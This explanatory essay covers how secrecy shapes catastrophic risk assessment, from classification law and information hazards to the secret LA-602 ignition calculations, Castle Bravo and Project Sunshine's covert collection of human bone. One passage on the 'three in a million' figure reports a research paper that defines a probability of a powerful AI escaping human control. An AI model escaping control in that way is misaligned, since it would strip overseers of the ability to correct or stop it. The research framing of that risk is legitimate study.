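# Classified and open research in assessing catastrophic technology risk

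## Why assessments of catastrophic risk run into secrecy

A catastrophic risk assessment is a reasoned estimate of how likely a very large disaster is, how bad it would be, and how uncertain both figures are. Governments, academies of science, universities and companies have produced such estimates for nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and, in recent years, artificial intelligence. Most of these disasters have never happened, so assessors work from physical models, partial experiments and expert judgement. An insurer who misjudges the rate of house fires learns of the mistake from the next few years of claims, but someone who misjudges the chance of a man-made pandemic has no such record and depends on other scientists to read the work and point out errors.

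Secrecy can restrict access to both the evidence behind an assessment and the finished analysis. The assessor may need evidence that the public cannot see, such as the design of a weapon, an intelligence report on a foreign laboratory, or an AI model that its developer has not released. The analysis may itself be dangerous, since a good account of how a disaster could happen is of some use to a person who wants to cause one. A useful critic has to read both the evidence and the full analysis, but few people have permission, and many of them work for the organisation that commissioned the assessment.

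### What an assessment contains

In a 1981 paper, the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick reduced risk assessment to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Most assessments answer these in some form and add a statement of uncertainty, either a numerical range or a list of the assumptions that would change the answer if they were false.

Secrecy affects some parts of a risk assessment more than others. Suppose a government asks whether an AI model could help a small group start an epidemic. To describe what could go wrong, the assessor needs test results that belong to the company that made the model. The likelihood depends on whether any group is trying and how skilled its members are, and intelligence agencies hold the best evidence on that. Estimates of the consequences come largely from published epidemiology, so an outsider could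 check the death toll quite thoroughly but would have no way to check the probability.

### Three kinds of restricted evidence

Classified information is material that a government has formally ruled secret. To read it, a person needs a security clearance, which is official permission granted after a background check, and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires it. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 set three levels of classification based on how much damage officials expect disclosure to cause. Britain has also used three levels since 2014, when it abolished several older ones, but its lowest level is not equivalent to the lowest American one.

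| United States | Damage expected from disclosure (US definition) | Nearest British level |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage to national security | Top Secret |
| Secret | Serious damage | Secret |
| Confidential | Damage | No exact counterpart since 2014 |
| Unclassified, including controlled unclassified information | Below the threshold for classification | Official, with a "sensitive" marking for the more delicate part |

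Britain counts Official as a classification, so nearly every paper a civil servant writes is classified at some level. A "classified" document may therefore be routine in Britain, though it is not supposed to be in the United States.

Controlled unclassified information is US government information that is not classified but cannot be freely released by its holders. It includes some export-controlled technical data and some details of weaknesses in power stations and other infrastructure. Readers need a lawful government purpose to see it, but they do not need a security clearance.

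Company-confidential material, such as an AI developer's internal test results, is secret because the company decides it is and backs that decision with contracts and trade-secret law. A security clearance gives its holder no right to see this material; the company has to agree, or a law has to compel it. An assessor who needs both classified and company-confidential evidence therefore has to obtain access to each separately, from different parties.

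### When the analysis itself is the hazard

The second half of the problem is usually called an information hazard, a name it got from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards*. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Some of his examples are minor, such as revealing the ending of a detective novel. The definition excludes false information, though that can also do damage.

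Bostrom sorted information hazards into types, some of which bear directly on risk assessment. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a weapon blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that would be useful even without the details. An attention hazard arises when somebody points out which of many already public facts matter. This last type is a problem for assessors because their job is to rank dangers. Even a report that draws only on published papers can save a hostile reader months of sorting. When work is identified as an information hazard, somebody still has to decide whether to publish it by weighing the potential harm against the value of letting others read it.

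### Tools for limiting publication

A government has the most control over work that it does or pays for. It can classify the results, and it can require many of the employees and contractors who have handled secrets to submit later manuscripts for prepublication review, which checks a text for security risks before it is published. Funding gives it less control over outsiders. An agency can write publication terms into a contract or decline to support a project, but a researcher with other money can ignore the agency. Under voluntary prepublication review, scientists outside government are asked to submit their papers but have no legal duty to do so. Physicists had similarly censored their own papers on nuclear fission during the Second World War.

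US law on nuclear weapons goes much further. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress revised in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to generate energy. Ordinary classification begins when an official decides that a document is secret, but Restricted Data is nicknamed "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the government removes it from the category. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

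There are limited exceptions. Under procedures the government published in 1967 and 1972, research on new methods of separating isotopes could stay open until it showed a reasonable potential for producing useful quantities of nuclear material. No other field of science has an equivalent statute, though some people have proposed classifying parts of AI research.

The most direct way for a government to keep information secret is prior restraint, an order that blocks publication in advance. American courts treat it with great suspicion. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

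### The Progressive case

Eight years later the government tried again, this time relying on the born-secret rule. The Wisconsin magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the activist Howard Morland had assembled from unclassified sources. In March 1979, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted an injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*

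Judge Robert Warren accepted that a hydrogen bomb could not be built in a basement, but thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid some dead-end approaches. The physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that the article's design concepts did not appear in the public literature; the magazine's experts disputed the danger. Warren considered appointing a panel of experts for the court but decided that it would only add more opinions. He then compared the two possible mistakes. Ruling wrongly against the magazine would infringe press freedom, while ruling wrongly against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." This is a weak form of catastrophic risk assessment because it depends almost entirely on how bad the worst outcome would be and very little on how likely it is.

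It then emerged that the government had declassified two secret weapons reports by mistake and that they had been on open shelves in the Los Alamos library. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all three concepts at issue. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin heard argument behind closed doors in June, could not tell whether foreign agents had read the reports, and kept the injunction in place. Other newspapers then published the information, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, and the government dropped the case. Morland's article appeared in November. No higher court ruled on the dispute, so whether the born-secret rule is constitutional remains unsettled.

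### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

No statute made research in cryptography, the science of codes, secret from the moment it was created. In 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that publishes journals, to warn that papers on encryption might break federal rules on arms exports. Journalists found that he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, considered asking Congress for new powers but concluded that he had no realistic chance of getting them.

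In 1981 a study group under the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented and opposed any restraint on research outside government. Martin Hellman, a leading cryptographer at Stanford, pointed out that an author whom a journal turned away could still present the work in a public talk.

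Cryptographers voluntarily submitted papers to the NSA for review for about a decade, but the arrangement broke down as businesses took up encryption and the field grew. Meanwhile, the NSA had turned to methods that did not depend on goodwill, including reviewing grant applications and influencing national encryption standards. Voluntary review probably needs an agency whose requests authors find reasonable and a field small enough that most authors know whom they are dealing with, as cryptography was for only a few years.

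### The presumption of openness

While the NSA was collecting manuscripts, there was also a broader argument about university science. Officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was using American research to build weapons. The Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation, which funds much US academic research, sponsored a study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The National Academies published the study as *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

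Corson's panel agreed that the leak of technology was real and that a significant part of it had damaged national security. But among the cases of critical loss it examined, the panel found no documented example that resulted directly from open scientific communication. Espionage, legal purchases of equipment and illegal trade had done more harm. The panel explained that published basic science rarely has a direct military use. Weapons programmes lack know-how, the practical "recipe" for making something work, which people acquire through long hands-on contact and hardly ever from a paper.

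The panel thought secrecy would also do harm at home, by slowing the discovery of errors and driving good researchers out of the fields that mattered most to defence. Open review exposed new ideas to the best critics in the world. The National Academies preferred a strategy they called "security by accomplishment", in which a country stays safe by staying ahead rather than through secrecy. The panel concluded that most university research should be unrestricted, that the government should classify university research only in rare cases, and that some limited control short of classification might be justified in a few specific areas.

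The evidence for this was respectable but narrower than people sometimes assume. The panel itself warned that the lack of documented cases did not show a lack of Soviet intent, and that a good deal of basic knowledge had certainly reached the Soviets. It was also considering a rival state that might gain ground over years, which a country can offset by advancing faster. Staying ahead helps less when a single misuse could be the catastrophe. The argument from know-how also supports publishing a paper only if the paper leaves out the recipe, and a detailed account of how a disaster could happen may include it.

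Three years later the panel's main conclusion became policy. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), also called National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It says these results should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded research, the government is to use classification, and each agency must decide whether to classify the work before awarding the money. The policy was intended to eliminate any middle category between classified and unrestricted research.

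Part of the grey zone remained. The directive allows agencies to review projects for classification after they have begun, and it forbids other restrictions "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes." Physics Today noted at the time that this exception allowed restrictions under munitions and export laws, and reported that Robert McFarlane, the president's national security adviser, had made the same point to agencies in a covering memorandum. For risk assessment, the directive's definition of the research it covers matters as much as the exception. The definition excludes proprietary research, so the directive does not protect an AI company's unpublished tests. The directive also gives universities no right to see evidence that is already classified.

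Later administrations have kept the policy. In June 2008 the Defense Department told its agencies to place no security restrictions on access to unclassified fundamental research, as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*. Under Secretary Ashton Carter later wrote, in a memorandum reproduced by the First Amendment Coalition, that classification is "the only appropriate mechanism" when control is necessary. In early 2026, legal commentators still treated NSDD-189 as current in Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*. They also noted that US export rules follow it by generally requiring no dual-use export licence for technology that arises from fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions.

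In 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, ordered 30 American institutions to audit their links with foreign partners it had flagged as security concerns. They had to report their findings by 31 August, and their federal funding was tied to compliance, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Orders Research Partner Audits From 30 Universities* (2026). The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026) describes American research as open and proposes to bar high-risk entities, including listed Chinese military companies, from fundamental research funding. These measures govern who gets funding and whom they work with, but the results can still be published. On classified work, the strategy leans towards wider access. It calls for faster clearances for scientists outside government, more contact between federally funded researchers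 and security officials "at classified levels where appropriate", and less over-classification, which keeps qualified people out.

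## The secret wartime check on igniting the atmosphere

Physicists began keeping fission research secret before any government required it. German chemists split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and within weeks Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that a chain of these splits might power a bomb. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was working on the same problem, and asked him to hold back results that Germany could use. Joliot-Curie refused, and that spring his group published evidence that each fission releases several neutrons, the particles that split further nuclei. Szilard and his colleagues then published their own measurements, since waiting no longer served a purpose.

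The Americans tried again to limit publication in 1940. Two researchers at Berkeley had just published the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British scientists protested. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, helped to organise a committee under the National Research Council, and journal editors agreed to send it their sensitive manuscripts. Nobody had a legal duty to comply, but authors generally did, and some papers came out only after the war.

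The most valuable result that physicists withheld was probably the American finding that graphite absorbs few neutrons and would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, quote an account of this episode from a history by Arvin Quist of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Secrecy helped the Allies by leaving the German error uncorrected. But the American bomb project was just as capable of making an error that no outsider could correct, and by 1942 it had to check a calculation on which everyone's life might depend.

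### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, who would later direct the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to work on the bomb's design. They included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and five others, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Teller was already interested in weapons based on fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. He asked whether a fission bomb could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and whether the energy released would heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. The hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry.

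Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Drawing on Compton's memoir, Wiescher and Langanke (2024) report in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the two men concluded that only further experiments could confirm there was no danger. Meanwhile, Bethe went through Teller's calculation and found assumptions he thought unjustified. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he told an interviewer in 1982, as quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

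By July 1945, when the project exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico, the theorists had satisfied themselves that it would not ignite the atmosphere. Bethe's estimates put the temperature and pressure of the explosion well below what ignition required. But nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the case rested on theory. The written record from before the test is also thin. Konopinski and Teller seem to have written a report in 1943, but it is known only from references in other documents. In October 1945 Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the first test had carried more risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because the earlier conclusions relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to exaggerate the difference.

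Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, claimed in a comment the center published that physicists did the calculations only after the Trinity test. Bethe's account contradicts this, though the fullest surviving analysis dates from thirteen months after the test.

Some people at the test site had heard of the idea, mostly as a joke. Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world or only New Mexico. James Conant, a chemist and one of the project's senior overseers, expected a quick flash. When the light lasted for seconds, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, later wrote that he knew of no evidence that the scientists had ever raised the question with the civilian authorities. If they never did, only the people building the bomb had judged the risk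 acceptable.

### How LA-602 compares gains with losses

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret Los Alamos report (LA-602) dated 14 August 1946. President Truman had signed the Atomic Energy Act, the source of the born-secret rule, two weeks earlier.

They compared the rate at which burning nitrogen adds energy to hot air with the rate at which radiation removes it. If the gain ever exceeds the loss, the hot region can heat its surroundings and spread, but if the loss is always greater, the fire goes out. They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor", so any value above 1 means the air cools.

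For the gain, the rate for each nitrogen nucleus is roughly

½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

N is the number of nitrogen nuclei per unit volume. ⟨σv⟩ is the average product of the nuclei's relative speed and their cross-section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. The factor of one half avoids counting each collision twice. The last term is the energy released by one fusion, in millions of electronvolts (MeV).

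The cross-section was the weak point because nobody had measured it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they lacked knowledge. They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei would react nearly every time they touched, which gives a cross-section of about two barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). In one version of the calculation they kept this value even at low energies, where electrical repulsion holds the nuclei apart. They also assumed that every reaction released 17.7 MeV, the yield of the most energetic plausible outcome. Physicists had already measured nitrogen's reactions with neutrons and with alpha particles (helium nuclei), and those cross-sections peaked at only about an eighth of a barn.

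Fast fragments from a fusion reaction share their energy first with other nuclei, then more slowly with the surrounding electrons. The electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and the energy escapes because air is transparent to these rays. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that this loss exceeded the energy gained from fusion at every temperature they considered. They also looked at hydrogen, in case an explosion over the sea threw up clouds of steam, and concluded that it would not add enough to change the answer.

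The margin shrank as the temperature rose, however, and fell to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. That temperature is over 100 billion degrees, while the air around a bomb of the time reached about one million. The thin margin therefore applied to air roughly 100,000 times hotter than a real bomb could make it.

The fire would also need to start in a sphere at least about 57 metres in radius, because in a smaller pocket of hot air the energetic particles escape before they can cause more reactions. By the report's arithmetic, heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

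The report's abstract concludes that a chain reaction in air is impossible and explains why larger bombs would not start one. In a big enough volume, escaping radiation collides with hot electrons and takes energy from them, an effect known as inverse Compton scattering, so the fire loses energy faster as it grows. Wiescher and Langanke, however, read the abstract as leaving open a danger from much larger bombs.

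Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less confident on the final page. They called it "unreasonable to expect" that the nitrogen reaction could spread, but saw a distant chance that a more complex form of burning might sustain itself. They added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They considered further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

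### What the public heard

Bethe (1946) published a version of the argument, with the same conclusion, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March, before the secret report existed. People were then worried about the Navy's coming atomic tests at sea. Bethe compared the air around a bomb with the centre of a star, which is about twenty times hotter. Even there, the reactions between hydrogen and carbon take millions of years, at least 10¹⁴ times as long as an explosion. Stars keep burning because their radiation escapes so slowly, whereas a small pocket of hot water or air cools almost at once.

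Bethe treated the comparison with stars only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' figures for stellar temperatures were themselves theoretical. He said that any improved bomb would need its own detailed check before a test. Time reported that he had also told the Senate's atomic energy committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who specialised in high pressures, had written to Bethe about the underwater test that same month. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but said that to an outsider the case for running even a slight risk of such a disaster looked "exceedingly weak". He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it later found the safety argument flimsy. Bethe's article gave readers like Bridgman the reasoning and the main numbers, but not the full calculation.

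### The "three in a million" figure

Many accounts add that Compton put the chance of disaster at three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, written after she talked to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. In Buck's telling, Compton would have stopped the project if calculation had put the chance above about three in a million, and the result was "slightly less". The number was therefore originally a limit on the risk Compton would accept. Buck gave no calculation for the result, and LA-602 contains no equivalent figure, because a safety factor compares two rates of energy flow and is not a probability.

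The interview is doubtful evidence. Nautilus points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived the figure in 1975, Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

Later writers have also changed the number. The science journalist John Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure, and the Guardian repeated that version in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). The article covered *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), in which the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students use the name "Compton constant" for the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control. They call the Compton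 story apocryphal and put the limit at 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times Buck's figure. The original passage is at most weak evidence that Compton had some limit in mind, and it cannot show what anyone calculated in 1945.

Bethe's reply leaves out the chance that the physicists' reasoning was wrong, which they also had to consider in 1945. Whether air can burn is a fact of physics, not a matter of probability, but an overlooked reaction or a faulty assumption could have made their conclusion worthless, however large the calculated margin. Nobody seems to have estimated the chance of such an error.

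### Castle Bravo and the limits of secret checking

The physicists who checked the ignition question were among the best in the world. Bethe had worked out the main reactions that power the Sun, and Teller had helped develop the method for calculating fusion rates in stars. They had a strong motive to get it right, since they and their families would have died with everyone else. But there were only a handful of them, all from within the project, and Teller, who had raised the alarm, co-wrote the report that dismissed it. No physicist outside the project could look for a step they had all missed.

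The same community did get a secret calculation wrong a few years later. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. The designers expected a yield of about six megatons and got 15, according to a picture caption in the 2025 reprint of Bethe's 1950 article on the hydrogen bomb. *Experiment in Annihilation*, which relies on newspaper reports from April 1954, puts the expected yield at four to six megatons and the actual yield at about 14.

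Bravo's designers had left out a nuclear reaction, so their prediction of its yield would have been far too low even with perfect arithmetic. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that neutrons would turn the lighter one, lithium-6, into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and they expected lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing. But the very fast neutrons in the explosion also broke up lithium-7, producing more tritium and therefore more fusion.

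This does not make LA-602 unsound. Bravo's designers needed a best estimate of the yield, so missing a reaction led to a wrong answer. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller needed only an upper limit, and they deliberately assumed a far stronger nitrogen reaction than they expected. That protects against a bad measurement of a known reaction, but much less against a process nobody has thought of, the possibility they left open on their last page. Bravo shows that able people with full access to secret data could overlook an important reaction, though it does not prove that outside reviewers would have caught the lithium error. A claim of three in a million would therefore have needed much more support than one group's calculation.

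### Later measurements and open publication

The experiments that LA-602 called for began in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure fusion between nitrogen nuclei and between oxygen nuclei. Alexander Zucker, a young physicist on the project, later said that for security reasons nobody had told him directly why the data mattered. The measured chance of fusion was lower than LA-602 had assumed in 1946. In 1952 Breit, who had helped set up the wartime review of fission papers, re-examined atmospheric ignition in another classified report.

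The government declassified both reports on 2 February 1973. Wiescher and Langanke date the release of LA-602 to 1979, but a letter from December 1975 already lists it as declassified, so the earlier date must be right. Buck's figure had been in print for fourteen years by 1973, and until then no outsider could have compared it with the report.

The letter came from Roger Batzel, director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, after Dudley's article had prompted an official inquiry. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, described new computer calculations with assumptions even more pessimistic than those of 1946. His staff set the nitrogen cross-section at five times the size of the nuclei and simulated a 375-megaton explosion, far larger than any real one. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy. For the sea, they simulated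 a 500-megaton explosion in water with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, the heavy hydrogen that fuses most easily there. Fusion added only 0.006 per cent to the explosion's energy. Batzel also cited published measurements of nitrogen fusion from 1974, which agreed with the theory Bethe had relied on.

Dudley was wrong about the physics, and Batzel was scathing about him, but Dudley's article led to a better calculation. In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published it in full in *Physical Review A*, where any physicist could check it. They ruled out a self-spreading nuclear explosion in the Earth's air or oceans under any circumstances. They also calculated that such an explosion on another planet would require an ocean with about twenty times as much deuterium as ours and a 20-million-megaton bomb to set it off.

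## Fallout from nuclear tests, from secret study to public panels

Physicists could settle the ignition question largely by calculation. Fallout, the radioactive debris that comes down after a nuclear explosion, was harder to assess because the harm depended on winds, soil, cows and the bones of growing children. By the early 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the country's nuclear weapons programme, wanted to know how many bombs could explode before long-lived debris endangered people worldwide. It began studying this in secret, but within three years public panels in two countries had reported on fallout from tests.

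### Project Sunshine

An earlier secret AEC study, Project Gabriel, had identified strontium-90 as the most dangerous long-term product of a nuclear explosion. Strontium behaves chemically like calcium, so when it falls on pasture it passes through cows into milk and lodges in people's bones, where its radiation can cause bone cancer and leukaemia. Its half-life is about 29 years. Gabriel's scientists had almost no measurements of how much strontium-90 had reached people.

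In the summer of 1953 the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, held a conference on fallout in California. Willard Libby, a University of Chicago chemist who became an AEC commissioner the next year, led the work. RAND's classified report, *Worldwide Effects of Atomic Weapons* (1953), set out a sampling programme called Project Sunshine. University scientists took part from the start, and RAND listed contributors from Harvard Medical School, Johns Hopkins and Notre Dame, as well as the US Weather Bureau. But the organisers told guests to classify the invitation letter or return it by registered mail.

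The plan called for 72 human samples to represent the world's population. Twelve would come from each of six places: Boston, a farming area in Kansas or Iowa, another in Utah or Idaho, South America, England and Japan. Each set of twelve would include four samples from each of three age groups, and half would be teeth.

To measure a sample, chemists burned it to ash, separated the strontium and counted its radioactive decays. They divided the result by the amount of calcium so they could compare a baby's skeleton with an adult's rib. One "Sunshine unit" was a trillionth of a curie of strontium-90 per gram of calcium, or about two decays a minute. The *Cumulative List, Chicago Sunshine Results* includes a baby stillborn on 30 July 1953, whose bones left 57 grams of ash and gave a reading of about 0.36 units. Bone ash is a little over a third calcium, so the whole sample produced only about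 17 decays a minute, and the laboratories needed a lot of bone to measure such a faint signal.

RAND estimated that tests had scattered several kilograms of strontium-90 around the world in less than a decade, probably enough to detect everywhere. Its most important figure, the "permissible accumulated yield", was the total explosive energy that countries could release before the strontium in people's bones reached a safety limit. This figure was very uncertain in 1953. In the preface to an unclassified edition three years later, RAND warned that the absolute values needed correction and that Libby had since arrived at a lower "limit".

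### How the project obtained human bone

The researchers particularly wanted the bones of young children, which were taking up strontium as they grew. They could not explain why without revealing the study, so they told doctors and hospitals that they were measuring natural radium. Deseret News' *Skulduggery Used to Collect Human Tissue for Fallout Tests* reports that Robert Dudley of the AEC's biophysics branch advised a colleague to tell one contact a story "not in conflict with the one which we are using". Dudley used the same story in a letter to his father, whose missionary organisation had contacts in India. When the AEC wanted specimens from South America, it sent the Rockefeller Foundation a letter containing the cover story. The AEC eventually obtained samples from 20 foreign countries.

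By January 1955 the project could no longer get stillborn babies, and Libby told a secret meeting that there were great gaps in the data. He said that anyone who could do "a good job of body snatching" would be serving their country. The Houston Press quotes the remark in an account of how the project obtained bodies in Houston. Laurence Kulp, a geochemist at Columbia University who ran much of the bone work, had told the meeting about "poverty cases" in the city. Forty years later he said that he had meant unclaimed bodies and that, as far as he could recall, his laboratory had obtained all its bone legally.

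His explanation appears in the 1995 *ACHRE Report* of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton had appointed to investigate Cold War radiation research. The committee found clear evidence that officials had kept the tissue collection secret for public relations reasons. It had more trouble finding a national security reason in documents from the time, and surviving participants could not easily reconstruct one. It also noted that people who used the cover story had excused it as a partial truth.

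Secrecy kept critics out and also made the sample worse, because the project had to take whatever bodies its contacts could supply. The researchers doubted that these people, or the bones they had from them, were representative. Thomas Shipman, who headed the health division at Los Alamos, complained in 1956 of a "complete lack of administration". The project returned to the news in 2001, when Australia's health ministry began investigating whether hospitals had sent babies' remains to it without their parents' permission, as ABC News' *World Wakes Up to Horrific Scientific History* reported.

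### Castle Bravo's fallout

The AEC might have kept Sunshine secret for much longer if the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 had gone as planned. The bomb was far more powerful than its designers predicted, and it threw up pulverised coral that came down as radioactive ash over inhabited islands to the east. More than 200 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen were in its path. The US military took two to three days to evacuate the islanders, many of whom developed skin burns and lost hair. A military medical team examined them for *Study of Response of Human Beings Accidentally Exposed to Significant Fallout Radiation* (Cronkite, Bond and colleagues). The AEC said publicly that the islanders were well.

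The ash also fell on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. Its 23 crew members were ill by the time they reached their home port two weeks later, and the radio operator died in September. The islanders had been under American control, but the boat had docked in Japan with debris on its deck, so Japanese doctors could examine the men and Japanese chemists could analyse the ash without American permission. Newspapers reported the story within days, and dealers were soon throwing away radioactive fish.

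The AEC waited until February 1955 to publish an account of the fallout, which said that about 7,000 square miles had been dangerously contaminated. The next day Libby told Congress about a planned survey of radioactivity in the Pacific. He had classified the survey's purpose and results as secret, partly to avoid reviving fears in Japan about contaminated fish.

### What the debris revealed about the bomb

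There was a better reason for keeping some of the Sunshine data secret. In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion sets off fusion, and the fast neutrons from fusion can split a surrounding layer of ordinary uranium. That last stage produces most of the fallout. Anyone who knew both a bomb's total yield and how much of it came from fission would have a strong clue to the design.

Hans Bethe, who had helped to settle the ignition question, thought the AEC could publish the study anyway. In December 1954 he wrote to Libby that people at home and abroad were worried and that the truth would calm them. He proposed stating the permissible amount of testing in fission yield alone, because without the total yields readers could not work out the proportion that came from fission. The historian Alex Wellerstein reproduces the letter in *Bethe on SUNSHINE and Fallout (1954)* (2012).

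As an experiment, Bethe asked Philip Morrison, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb but no longer had access to secrets, to work out what he could from published reports of the Bravo accident. Morrison put the fission yield at 0.2 to 0.6 megatons and concluded that most of it came from the trigger. The true fission yield was about 10 megatons of the 15-megaton total. Bethe took the error as evidence that the fallout data were safe to release.

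As Wellerstein points out, one physicist's wrong answer was poor evidence for that, and others were already coming closer to the right one. Japanese chemists had found uranium-237 in the ash from the *Lucky Dragon*. That isotope forms when very fast neutrons hit ordinary uranium, so its presence suggested a uranium layer around the fusion fuel. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London who had left the Manhattan Project, used the Japanese results to describe the three-stage design in print in 1955. Ralph Lapp, an American physicist, reached roughly the same conclusion, and a version of it appeared in *Life* magazine that December. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own two-stage hydrogen bomb.

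Libby came to agree with Bethe and began to present the findings himself. In *The Radioactive Fallout and Radioactive Strontium*, a speech released to the press, Libby (1956) said Project Sunshine had shown that the long-term effects of high-yield weapons were smaller than people generally supposed. That year, the AEC released the 1953 report with the classified data removed.

The first large set of human results came out in *Science* in February 1957. Kulp and two Columbia colleagues reported that the average person in late 1955 had about 0.12 Sunshine units in their bones, roughly a ten-thousandth of the limit for radiation workers. A few people had ten times the average. Kulp and his colleagues expected the average to reach one or two units by 1970 from the strontium already released. The paper drew on about 500 samples from a collection of more than 1,500, according to a New York Times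 story, *In 1950's, U.S. Collected Human Tissue to Monitor Atomic Tests* (1995). Publication allowed other scientists to dispute the figures. The comparison with the worker limit was less reassuring than it sounds, because that limit applied to healthy adults at work and children were also absorbing strontium.

### The American and British reports of 1956

After Bravo, several American scientific societies called for an independent study. The National Academy of Sciences agreed to do one, and the Rockefeller Foundation paid for it. More than 100 scientists served on six committees on genetics, pathology, meteorology, oceans, agriculture and radioactive waste. Some were government employees, but they took part as individuals. Much of the fallout data came from the AEC's monitoring.

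In its report of 12 June 1956, the Academy estimated that fallout would give the average American about a tenth of a roentgen (a unit of radiation exposure) over 30 years if testing continued at the same rate, compared with about 3 roentgens from medical X-rays. The geneticists nevertheless held that any dose to the reproductive organs would cause some harmful mutations, and recommended that the average person receive no more than 10 roentgens from man-made sources by the age of 30. They disagreed about whether to estimate the total harm. Hermann Muller, who had discovered that X-rays cause mutations, thought an estimate would be useful, while Sewall Wright doubted that it would mean much.

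AEC officials found the report reassuring about tests. It did not cover nuclear war, the concern that prompted Gabriel and Sunshine, because the Academy's president, Detlev Bronk, said he could not define an atomic war. That left the subject to later scientists and UN panels.

Britain's Medical Research Council published its report on the same day. The council's secretary, Harold Himsworth, chaired the committee, whose members included the geneticist Lionel Penrose, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill and John Cockcroft, who directed the government's atomic research laboratory at Harwell. Through Cockcroft, the committee could draw on official measurements. It called the external radiation from tests negligible at the current rate but was more cautious about strontium. It warned that if countries tested more hydrogen bombs, strontium levels might start to harm a small number of people within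 the lifetime of some of those already alive.

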